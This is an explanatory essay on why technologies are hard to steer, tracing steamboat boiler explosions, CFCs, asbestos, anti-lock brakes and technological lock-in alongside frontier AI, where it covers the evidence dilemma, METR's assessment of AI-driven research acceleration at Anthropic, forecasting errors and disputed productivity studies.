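# Why new technologies such as advanced AI are hard to steer toward good outcomes, and what "safety" means when their effects are not yet understood

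## What does it mean to steer a technology?

Steering a technology means deliberately changing what people develop, in what order, how fast or for what use, to change the outcome. Governments, firms and scientists have tried to steer steam power, nuclear energy, pesticides and gene editing, and have repeatedly faced the same difficulty. A new technology is fairly easy to change, but nobody yet knows much about what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, a great deal depends on it and change is slow. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the current case. The high-pressure steam engine is an earlier case, old enough for historians to work out who knew what, and when.

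### High-pressure steam

The first American steamboats ran on low-pressure engines, with steam at 4 to 8 pounds per square inch. These engines were heavy and too weak for the currents of the Mississippi and the Ohio. Oliver Evans in Philadelphia and Richard Trevithick in England had developed a lighter engine that used steam at far higher pressure, and by the mid-1830s a version of it had replaced the old design on the western rivers. Boats there ran at 50 to 125 pounds at first and at more than 200 by the mid-1850s (Bernhardt, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, 2008), and many of them blew up.

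The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), uses this history as an example of a technology that developed faster than the science behind it. Engineers quickly learned about thermodynamics, the strength of materials and the action of steam in the cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler, how corrosion affected it, or why it burst. According to Leveson, attempts to add safety devices failed for this reason, and accident rates fell only well after the middle of the century.

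Safety devices for steamboat boilers failed in several ways. An ordinary safety valve let steam out when the pressure lifted a weighted lever, but engineers who needed more power against a strong current held the valve shut. Floats that signalled low water in the boiler clogged in the muddy river. French law required plates of an alloy that would melt if the boiler grew too hot, but losing all its steam in mid-river put a boat in danger because it had no power. Steam pressure could also force some of the metals out of the alloy and make it unreliable, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

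Experts disagreed about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water broke down into hydrogen, which ignited. Others suspected electricity, or cold water flashing into steam on red-hot iron. In 1830 the US Treasury agreed to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out. Its investigators blew up test boilers in a quarry, and by 1836 they had disproved the hydrogen theory and shown that injecting water into a boiler full of hot steam lowered the pressure. Few people on the rivers heard of these findings. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, note that the report came out in only 500 copies, apart from a serial version in the Institute's journal. In 1849 the commissioner of patents published long extracts from it in a new report that ran to 10,000 copies.

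The U.S. Congress was slow as well. In 1824, after an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, the House of Representatives considered outlawing high-pressure boilers but dropped the idea. A bill for federal inspections failed in 1832. On 25 April 1838, the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151, but *Invention & Technology* gives figures of more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which imply more than 180 deaths. Congress passed the first federal steamboat act that July. It required inspections twice a year but set no criteria for them, and the boat's owner paid the inspector. On 30 August 1852, Congress passed a second act, which created a proper inspection service, licensed engineers and pilots, and required a yearly pressure test and a safety valve locked against tampering.

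Thousands of people had already died. The historian Louis Hunter estimated 3,270 deaths between 1816 and 1848. A steamboat captain counted 2,563 for 1818 to 1848, a figure many later writers repeated, and a 1993 recount by David Denault found 2,221 for roughly the same years.

These totals don't show how much safer each mile of travel became, because travel was growing so fast. Langlois and colleagues divided explosions on the western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. The average of their yearly rates fell from about 0.044 explosions per million person-miles in 1825–29 to about 0.009 in 1847–51, before any effective law existed. They credit mechanics who made many small improvements, and perhaps owners who supervised their crews more closely. The 1838 act had no measurable effect, but after the 1852 act the average fell again, to about 0.002. Something else might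 have changed around 1852, they acknowledge, but their estimates suggest that the law, and especially its pressure test, caused the drop. Because travel grew some 35-fold between 1825 and 1851, their rates imply that deaths rose from about 30 in 1825 to about 150 in 1851, even though boats had become much safer.

Leveson's version therefore needs some correction, because safety improved before the science caught up. The measure that seems to have helped most was a pressure test that required very little science. An inspector pumped water into the boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, and a weak boiler gave way whatever theory of explosions the inspector believed. A committee of the British House of Commons had recommended such tests, along with paired safety valves, in 1817. Lack of knowledge explains part of the 35-year delay, and dislike of federal interference in private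 business explains much of the rest.

### What people can steer, and who does it

An emerging technology is one whose uses, users and effects are still taking shape. Steam navigation was one from 1807, when Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat, until about the end of the 1830s. By then, in Hunter's judgement, the western engine had reached its developed form.

During those decades people could still choose its direction. Many eastern boats kept low-pressure engines, and Congress at least discussed banning high-pressure ones. The order in which inventions arrived also mattered. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did. An independent pump, which rivermen called the "doctor", solved this, but it came into wide use only shortly before 1852, when the rivers were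 already crowded. As for pace, New York had given Fulton and his backer a monopoly on steam navigation in its waters, which seems to have slowed steamboat building, though nobody had designed it to do so. Building boomed when the Supreme Court struck the monopoly down in 1824.

The use of steam boilers was the easiest thing for a law to regulate. The new inspections of 1852 applied only to passenger boats, and other boats stayed under the old system for many years. The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from 1881, counted 170 explosions in the United States in the previous year, which killed 259 people. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had the most explosions, 47, and only 15 were on vessels and at docks.

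Several groups steered the technology, often against one another. Developers chose the pressures and the materials. The Treasury decided to fund research on boilers. Courts and legislatures opened markets and set rules. Users also had influence, as when passengers urged captains to race. In the 1850s the Treasury installed an automatic heat alarm, the Evans safety guard, on hundreds of boats. The boats' engineers saw it as a nuisance that took away control of their own machinery, and Bernhardt writes that their rebellion had ended its use by the early 1860s.

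### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

How well people can steer a technology depends on what they know, and they can lack knowledge in more than one way. Risk, in the strict sense, means that the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known well enough to calculate with. By 1880 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was keeping national records of boiler explosions, and an insurer can use such records to set premiums.

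Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give their probabilities with any confidence. A boat owner in 1830 who ordered a bigger, higher-pressure boiler knew it might burst but could not reliably estimate the odds. Under ignorance, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. The members of Congress who argued over boilers in 1838 did not consider that carbon dioxide from burning fuel might warm the climate.

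Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, adds a fourth category, ambiguity, in which people disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them. Steamboat deaths, for example, led to a disagreement that a more accurate count would not settle. Hunter estimated that all steamboat accidents up to 1853 killed no more than 7,000 people, and he did not consider that number excessive given what the boats did for the West. A newspaper of about 1850 blamed such deaths on "a criminal disregard of life".

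Stirling arranges the four by asking separately about outcomes and about probabilities:

| | Probabilities well founded | Probabilities not well founded |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes well defined** | Risk | Uncertainty |
| **Outcomes contested or incomplete** | Ambiguity | Ignorance |

The standard way to compare two options is to multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. This method is sound under risk, but under uncertainty the probabilities are guesses. Under ambiguity, people cannot agree on the harms. Under ignorance, some outcomes are missing from the sum, and nobody can tell how much they would add. A real technology usually presents several of these conditions at once, and it can move between them. Decades of records turned the danger of a boiler bursting from an uncertainty into a risk, while effects on the climate were still not among the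 outcomes people considered.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge of Aston University gave the best-known account of why technology is hard to steer in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that in a technology's early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences to warrant" holding it back. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (both quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

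Later writers call the two halves of Collingridge's dilemma the information problem and the power problem. The word "warrant" in the first half refers to justification. A government in 1810 had the legal means to restrict high-pressure engines, but it could not have shown that the harm from them would outweigh the loss from restricting them. The second half is about entrenchment, the build-up of investment, habit and dependence around a technology. Most of Collingridge's work concerns ways to keep decisions reversible despite the dilemma. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma seldom engage with this part of his work.

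Steam boilers fit the dilemma only in part. Control came slowly, partly because people were confused about what caused the explosions. But once a serious law passed, explosions fell within a year or two, even though the boats were everywhere by then and the engine's design was long settled. The law made the technology safer by changing how people tested and ran it, without replacing the high-pressure engine. Late steering of this limited kind may be easier than the dilemma suggests, at least where the harm is visible, repeated and confined to one place at a time.

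### Does a technology follow its own course?

The dilemma assumes that control is possible early and hard later, but not everyone would accept both parts. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to the result. Its supporters can point to simultaneous invention. Evans and Trevithick developed high-pressure engines on opposite sides of the Atlantic, which suggests that someone else would have built one if neither had lived. On a strict version of this view, a society can prepare for a technology or suffer from it, but has little influence over what the technology is.

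At the other extreme is the view that society shapes technology freely. Historians and sociologists who take this view study the alternatives that existed before one design won, and the people whose needs decided which one did. For example, two kinds of steamboat engine were physically possible. Eastern boats, on calmer water, long kept the low-pressure engine. In the West, where rivers were shallow, fuel was plentiful, and capital and skilled labour were scarce, builders preferred an engine that was crude and wasteful but light and easy to repair.

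Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electric power systems, took a position between the two that he called technological momentum. People can readily influence a system while it is young. As it grows, it acquires equipment, trained workers, and companies and customers who want it to continue, and it comes to shape society more than society shapes it. People then have less choice over how it develops, though they don't necessarily lose all of it.

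Hughes's view fits the dilemma best because momentum makes timing matter. Under determinism, early control would fail as surely as late control. If society shaped technology freely at every stage, there would be no power problem, and it would always be sensible to wait for the facts. Hughes's view also fits the steamboat case better than either extreme. People could still choose the engine around 1810 but largely could not by 1840, while the rules for running it could still be changed in 1852.

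### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A single general-purpose system can write software, summarise a contract, answer a medical question or operate a computer, and its users keep finding tasks its developer had not planned for. Frontier AI is an emerging technology by the definition above, even though people already use it on a very large scale.

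In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and another programmer can in principle read them to learn what the software will do. Developers of frontier AI instead write a program that trains a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions or more adjustable numbers. The program feeds the network huge amounts of text and other data, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. Further training rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The developers choose the data, the rewards and the size of the network, but the system's behaviour results from the training. Nobody writes the rule by which it will answer a particular question, and reading the numbers does not readily reveal one. Developers therefore have to run and test a new model to find out what it can do.

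## Why does understanding of a technology's effects arrive late?

Developers of frontier AI, like developers of some earlier technologies, find out what their product does only after building it. Customers and governments usually learn about its effects on health, work or the environment even later. Some of this delay is unavoidable because the effects have not happened yet or depend on what users will do. Some also occurs because people withhold evidence or dispute warnings.

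### Making a thing work and predicting its effects

An inventor needs only one design that works in conditions they choose, and can see at once when an attempt fails. But predicting a technology's effects requires knowing about everything it will affect after people buy it. For example, mechanics built high-pressure boilers for decades before anyone could explain why they burst.

Refrigerators are a clearer case. Early models used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks poisoned people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, and his colleagues found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They checked for the dangers that chemists had in mind at the time. Animals could breathe the gas without obvious harm, and at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful and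 blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

The results were correct. CFCs hardly react with anything, so in ordinary use they don't burn or poison people. For the same reason, they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. One chlorine atom can then destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974. To foresee it in 1930, a chemist would have needed an instrument that could detect a few parts per trillion of a gas in air, and a theory of how a trace of chlorine could destroy ozone over and over. James Lovelock built such an instrument only in the late 1950s, and Sydney Chapman published the first chemical theory of the ozone layer in 1930. Midgley was ignorant in the strict sense, because nobody had identified ozone loss as a possible outcome.

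Scientists sometimes predict harm before anyone has detected it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses ozone depletion and global warming as examples in which the prediction prompted people to look for the harm. Even then, researchers got important details wrong. Based on the chemistry known in 1974, they expected ozone to thin gradually, high in the stratosphere. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than 30%. No model had forecast this, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

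### Users change their behaviour

Engineers can measure how well a brake works on a test track, but they cannot learn there how people will drive once they trust it. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can brake hard on a wet road and still steer. In the early 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted them to part of its fleet, and researchers compared those taxis with otherwise identical ones for three years (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994). The company's taxis had 747 accidents, and the ones with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share, though the difference could have been chance. Observers rode along without knowing which brakes each taxi had, and they noted that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less well and merged more carelessly. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues (1997) found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed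 the car ahead more closely.

Adaptation of this kind seldom cancels the whole benefit. Using data on far more crashes, Kahane and Dang of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration calculated in 2009 that anti-lock brakes reduced a car's overall crash involvement by about 6%. The net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Fewer cars hit pedestrians, or other cars on wet roads, but more cars ran off the road, and researchers still disagree about why. Nobody could have calculated these figures until millions of people had driven with the brakes for years.

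### Harms that take decades to appear

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist heat and are cheap to weave into cloth or mix into cement. The dust causes asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma usually appears 30 years or more after a person first breathes the fibres. Gee and Greenberg tell most of the history in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001).

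| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports that asbestos dust injures workers |
| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile mill |
| 1911 and 1917 | Britain's Factory Department looks into the matter and finds too little evidence to act |
| 1930 | Merewether and Price, two British inspectors, report scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 workers |
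| 1931 | Britain issues rules on dust in asbestos factories |
| 1955 | Richard Doll reports 11 lung cancer deaths among 113 long-serving workers, where national rates predicted 0.8 |
| 1960 | Wagner and colleagues link mesothelioma to asbestos in South Africa, including in people who had only lived near the mines |
| 1985 | Britain bans blue and brown asbestos |
| 1999 | Britain bans white asbestos, and the European Union requires all members to do so by 2005 |
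| 2024 | The United States bans white asbestos, the last kind it still imported |

Britain's full ban on asbestos came 101 years after Deane's report. Such delays do more harm when use is growing and the effects take a long time to appear. Suppose use of a material doubles every ten years and its harm takes 30 years to appear. By the time doctors see the first cases, people are using eight times as much as when those patients breathed it in. The harm also continues after a ban. Mesothelioma still killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain in the 2010s, mostly because of work they had done before 1980.

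A long delay also makes it easy to believe that the problem is over. In 1906 the London physician Montague Murray told a government committee about an asbestos worker who had died of scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten men from one workroom. Murray added that the disease was now less likely because factories were doing more to control dust. He could not have checked this, because the workers whose health would show whether he was right had only just started their jobs.

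### Less time to study AI

Asbestos fibres were the same in 1960 as in 1898, so each new study added to the ones before it. But frontier AI models change within months, so a careful study may describe a model that most people have stopped using.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put more weight on sudden leaps in capability, after which it might be impossible to reduce the risk.

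The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma but differs from it in two ways. First, Collingridge's government hesitates early on because it cannot justify a restriction, whereas a government facing the evidence dilemma may act early and get stuck with a bad rule. Second, waiting makes control harder in Collingridge's account, but in the evidence dilemma the harm may occur before the evidence arrives, however easy control would have been.

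It is hard to establish even how fast AI models are improving. The most detailed public estimate for one company is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if a program or another model can grade the answer, so the estimate is weak evidence about messier work.

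The figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Acceleration is therefore likely, but a doubling is only the central estimate. If the pace has doubled, a one-year study now ends about as far behind the newest model as a two-year study used to.

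METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. They guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out how much help that would take in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each contributes half of the progress and only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to triple for total progress to double. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each, tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Under a range of assumptions, Cotra gets a factor of four to nine, then raises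 it to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% share attributed to AI. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company also had a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and METR's finding about training does not rule that out. Once Tadepalli counts the extra experiments, AI's share drops below half. The size of that share matters for predicting how long the faster pace will last. Growth that depends on buying computers is easier to foresee, while better models could speed up the work on their successors. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

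### Evidence that only developers hold

Cotra and Tadepalli had to argue from simplified models because METR's grounds for the 80% figure are not public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

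Anthropic's reason has some force, because a list of which research methods had worked would help its competitors, and if they sped up too, everyone would have even less time to study the results. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the evidence was withheld for each purpose. Bot Mutiny also reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

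The access still let METR compare the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 with a private version and other internal data. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The public learned of these findings in November.

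Asbestos companies once had more control over what was published than Anthropic did. In 1936 several of them began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on terms that let them decide what to publish. In 1943 the laboratory's director, LeRoy Gardner, told them that most of a small group of mice had developed lung tumours. Lilienfeld's *The Silence* (1991) describes how the account published in 1951, after Gardner's death, left out the cancers. Doctors who read it could not know that anything was missing. METR, by contrast, had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

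People who cannot see a developer's internal results have to forecast from what the company releases, and lately most of them have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
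| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

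Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies came closest, though they were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. Their inside knowledge may explain their accuracy, but they also have a commercial interest in bold predictions. Habitual optimism would have done well even without inside knowledge in a period when progress kept beating expectations.

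Todd picked which forecasts to score, and some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that real progress was about 65% as fast as it described, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd's own forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may also prove too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The big errors were about what the models could do, and they matter for safety because people who expect a capability in 2030 do not prepare to study it in 2026.

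### Disagreement after adoption

A technology's effects can remain unclear even after it is in wide use, contrary to an assumption behind the Collingridge dilemma. Programmers adopted AI earlier and more heavily than almost any other profession, yet researchers still disagree about how much more programmers produce with it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

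Developers had started using AI in different months, so the researchers could separate its effect from other changes at the company. They compared each developer's output before and after starting, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If one developer's output rose by 30% and the comparison group's rose by 10%, for example, the researchers would attribute roughly 20 percentage points of the increase to AI.

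Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, but it kept growing with practice, and pull requests per developer reached about double in the tenth month. A study that stopped after a few weeks would have missed most of this gain. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of it. The added pull requests were larger than earlier ones, and colleagues did not have to undo a higher share of them.

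The extra work fell on reviewers. Each one handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. If reviewers are missing subtle faults, those faults may take years to surface. The researchers also caution that the exact size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable place to look for an effect.

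Earlier studies had given conflicting answers, as He and colleagues point out. In randomised trials, programmers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, while a public-sector study found no significant change. Pull requests are also only a proxy for productivity. A company could double them without producing many more programs that people want, if testing and other later steps held up the work or the extra code was less valuable. Whether AI appears to have made programmers more productive may therefore depend on where productivity is measured. In Stirling's terms this is ambiguity, which more data of the same kind will not remove.

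Wide adoption of a technology can make its effects harder to measure, even though it produces more data, because it leaves fewer people to compare users with. A randomised experiment could at least settle whether AI speeds up programmers' everyday work. METR ran one in 2025 and found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. It then began a second experiment to see whether newer tools had changed this. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) recounts that METR could not complete the second experiment because developers had come to rely on AI so much that they would not work without it in the control group.

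### Early warnings that people ignored

The European Environment Agency's case histories suggest that somebody often knew about a technology's harms early. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* examined 14 cases, including asbestos, benzene and overfishing, and a second volume in 2013 added leaded petrol and tobacco. In many of them, a doctor, inspector or scientist gave a credible warning decades before a government acted, and companies with money at stake disputed it. For example, doctors had reported by 1897 that benzene damaged workers' bone marrow. On this view, governments that plead a lack of information have often chosen not to look or not to believe the warnings.

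The agency chose cases in which the harm proved real, and anyone who works backwards from a known disaster is likely to find someone who predicted it. Such a collection is less likely to include warnings of harm that never happened, but an official at the time has to judge both kinds. In 1898, asbestos was one of four dusty trades that had drawn the inspectors' attention.

The objection fails outright for some technologies. In 1930, nobody could have warned Midgley about the ozone layer. The AI researchers whose median guess was 2054 were wrong, but they were not hiding anything or protecting a product. The objection does apply to AI when companies hold back evidence, because a fact that only a few employees know is of little help to a legislature.

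Asbestos falls somewhere between, and its century of delay divides into three periods. From 1898 to 1930 the information was missing but would have been easy to get. Merewether and Price's study took about two years and covered 363 workers. An inspector could have done much the same in 1911 if the Factory Department had wanted more evidence instead of treating the lack of it as settling the question. Between 1930 and 1960 officials knew about asbestosis but knew little or nothing about mesothelioma. The 1931 rules covered factories that made asbestos goods but left out most of the builders and insulation workers who used them. A government in those years had grounds for much stricter dust control, but hardly for a complete ban.

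After 1960, the information problem explains very little of the delay in acting on asbestos. By then, researchers had connected asbestos with two cancers, one of them in people who had never worked with it. World production still rose from about 2.2 million tonnes in 1960 to about 4.8 million in 1977, when it stopped rising. The objection therefore weakens the idea that ignorance explains all of a long delay much more than it weakens Collingridge's claim about the early years, when a technology is still easy to change.

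## Why is it hard to change course once the effects are known?

Removing a harm still costs money after people know about it. By the time researchers had linked asbestos to cancer, builders, shipyards and brake makers had organised their work around the material, and mining companies had money and jobs to defend. Leaded petrol followed a similar path. CFCs followed a different one, and comparing the cases helps to show what a late change of course requires.

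### How a technology becomes entrenched

Entrenchment usually begins with investment that a company cannot recover. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $60 a tonne in wages, fuel and materials. A safer factory would need $50 a tonne for these, plus $30 to repay the cost of building it. The money spent on the old factory is gone either way, so its owner compares $60 with $80 and keeps it running, even if someone starting from nothing would build the safer one. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that this is not irrational.

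Meanwhile, users rearrange their lives around the technology. A family that buys a car can move to a house far from shops and work, and would then lose much more by giving up the car than it gained by buying it.

Changing a technology is also hard when other equipment has to match it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines share it. After the American Civil War, most southern railways still had a gauge of five feet, about three inches wider than the usual northern one. In 1886 they moved one rail inwards on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. But the companies first had to prepare for months and agree on a date, because a line that changed alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

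By the time the effects are known, many people earn their living from the technology. Owners, workers and suppliers would each lose a lot from a change, so they have good reason to oppose it by hiring lawyers, lobbying legislators and paying for research. The people who would benefit would usually gain only a little each. Many of them don't know they are at risk, and some have not been born.

### Arthur's model

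Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because manufacturers learn from experience or because users gain from having the same thing as everyone else. Economists call this increasing returns. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how it can lead a market to settle on the worse of two technologies. In one example, option A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while option B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. If each adopter picks whichever option is worth more at the time, everyone picks A, even though B would be worth more after the first 30 adoptions.

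| Earlier adopters of the same option | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next adopter | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 20 |
| Value of B to the next adopter | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 34 |

The first adopter picks A because its return is 10 and B's is 4. The second does the same, and by the eleventh, A's return has risen to 11 while B's is still 4. Everyone keeps picking A, which is sensible for each person given the earlier choices, even though B would be the better option with more than thirty adopters.

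In the same example, steering people toward B becomes more expensive as more of them adopt A. Suppose a government pays each new adopter just enough to make B as attractive as A, and stops once B can compete without the payments. If it begins at the start, it pays 6 to each of the first ten adopters and 3 to each of the next ten, or 90 in total. If it begins after fifty people have adopted A, the total is 260, and after a hundred it is 510. But at the start the government can see only that A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, so it has no evidence to justify spending the 90.

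In that example A is bound to win. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) also describes a market in which the winner depends on luck. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, each buyer chooses the one they prefer. Sooner or later a run of buyers of one kind puts one technology, say A, so far ahead that even people who would have preferred B choose A, as does everyone after them. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes but not the order of their arrival could not have predicted the winner.

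Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that this happens often. If each buyer's benefit grows as others join, buyers who know the whole table and expect a large market can all choose B from the beginning. If B has an owner, the owner can also sell it at a loss to the first buyers and recover the money from later ones. With a hundred adopters, A yields a total value of 1,450 and B yields 1,750, even if early adopters never benefit from later improvements, so B's owner can afford to outbid A's. Arthur's model excludes these moves because nobody in it owns a technology or can wait for a better one.

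They also re-examine a favourite example of lock-in, the victory of the VHS video format over Sony's supposedly better Betamax. Sony had about two years' start in the United States, but this did not lock customers in. VHS machines overtook Betamax within months of going on sale there in 1977, mainly because customers preferred their larger cassettes, which could record for longer.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that the chance of profit corrects such mistakes is strong when buyers bear the consequences of their own choice, as they do with video recorders, but much weaker when the harm falls on others. A company selling a safer fuel cannot charge all the children who would have breathed the old fuel's fumes, so nobody earns the profit that is supposed to correct the mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis also distinguish choices that people regret only with hindsight from choices that someone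 knew to be wrong and could have corrected at a worthwhile cost. The choice of a technology whose harm is discovered late can start as the first kind and become the second.

### Collingridge's other obstacles

Genus and Stirling list several other things that Collingridge thought made technologies hard to correct, including the "hedging circle", which he found in the planning of electricity supply. Planners fear blackouts more than spare capacity, so they assume that demand will grow quickly and build large power stations. Because electricity is then plentiful, households and factories buy more equipment that uses it. Demand rises, and the planners conclude that their forecast was right. Insulating houses or building small local generators still looks risky to them, because they judge every option by the risk of failing to meet demand that their own building programme helped to create.

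Competition between firms or countries also makes it hard to change course. Once all the competitors expect the same future, they compete to reach it first and stop exploring alternatives. Large scale makes mistakes harder to correct too. Collingridge studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, all of which took years to build, came in large and expensive units, and needed specialised infrastructure. Operators of such systems may discover a fault in the first unit only when several more are half-finished. A system of many small units may cost more to run, but its owners can correct it piece by piece.

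Collingridge also blamed dogmatism among experts. Large organisations employ most of the specialists in their own technology, who tend to be optimistic about it and to judge it on narrow technical grounds. In the worst case, a few of them dominate the research. Genus and Stirling call this the "Kehoe" problem, after a scientist who studied lead.

### Lead in petrol

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock, the rattle made when part of the fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Alcohol also worked, but far more of it was needed and no company could control the supply. General Motors began selling leaded petrol in 1923 and the next year founded the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey.

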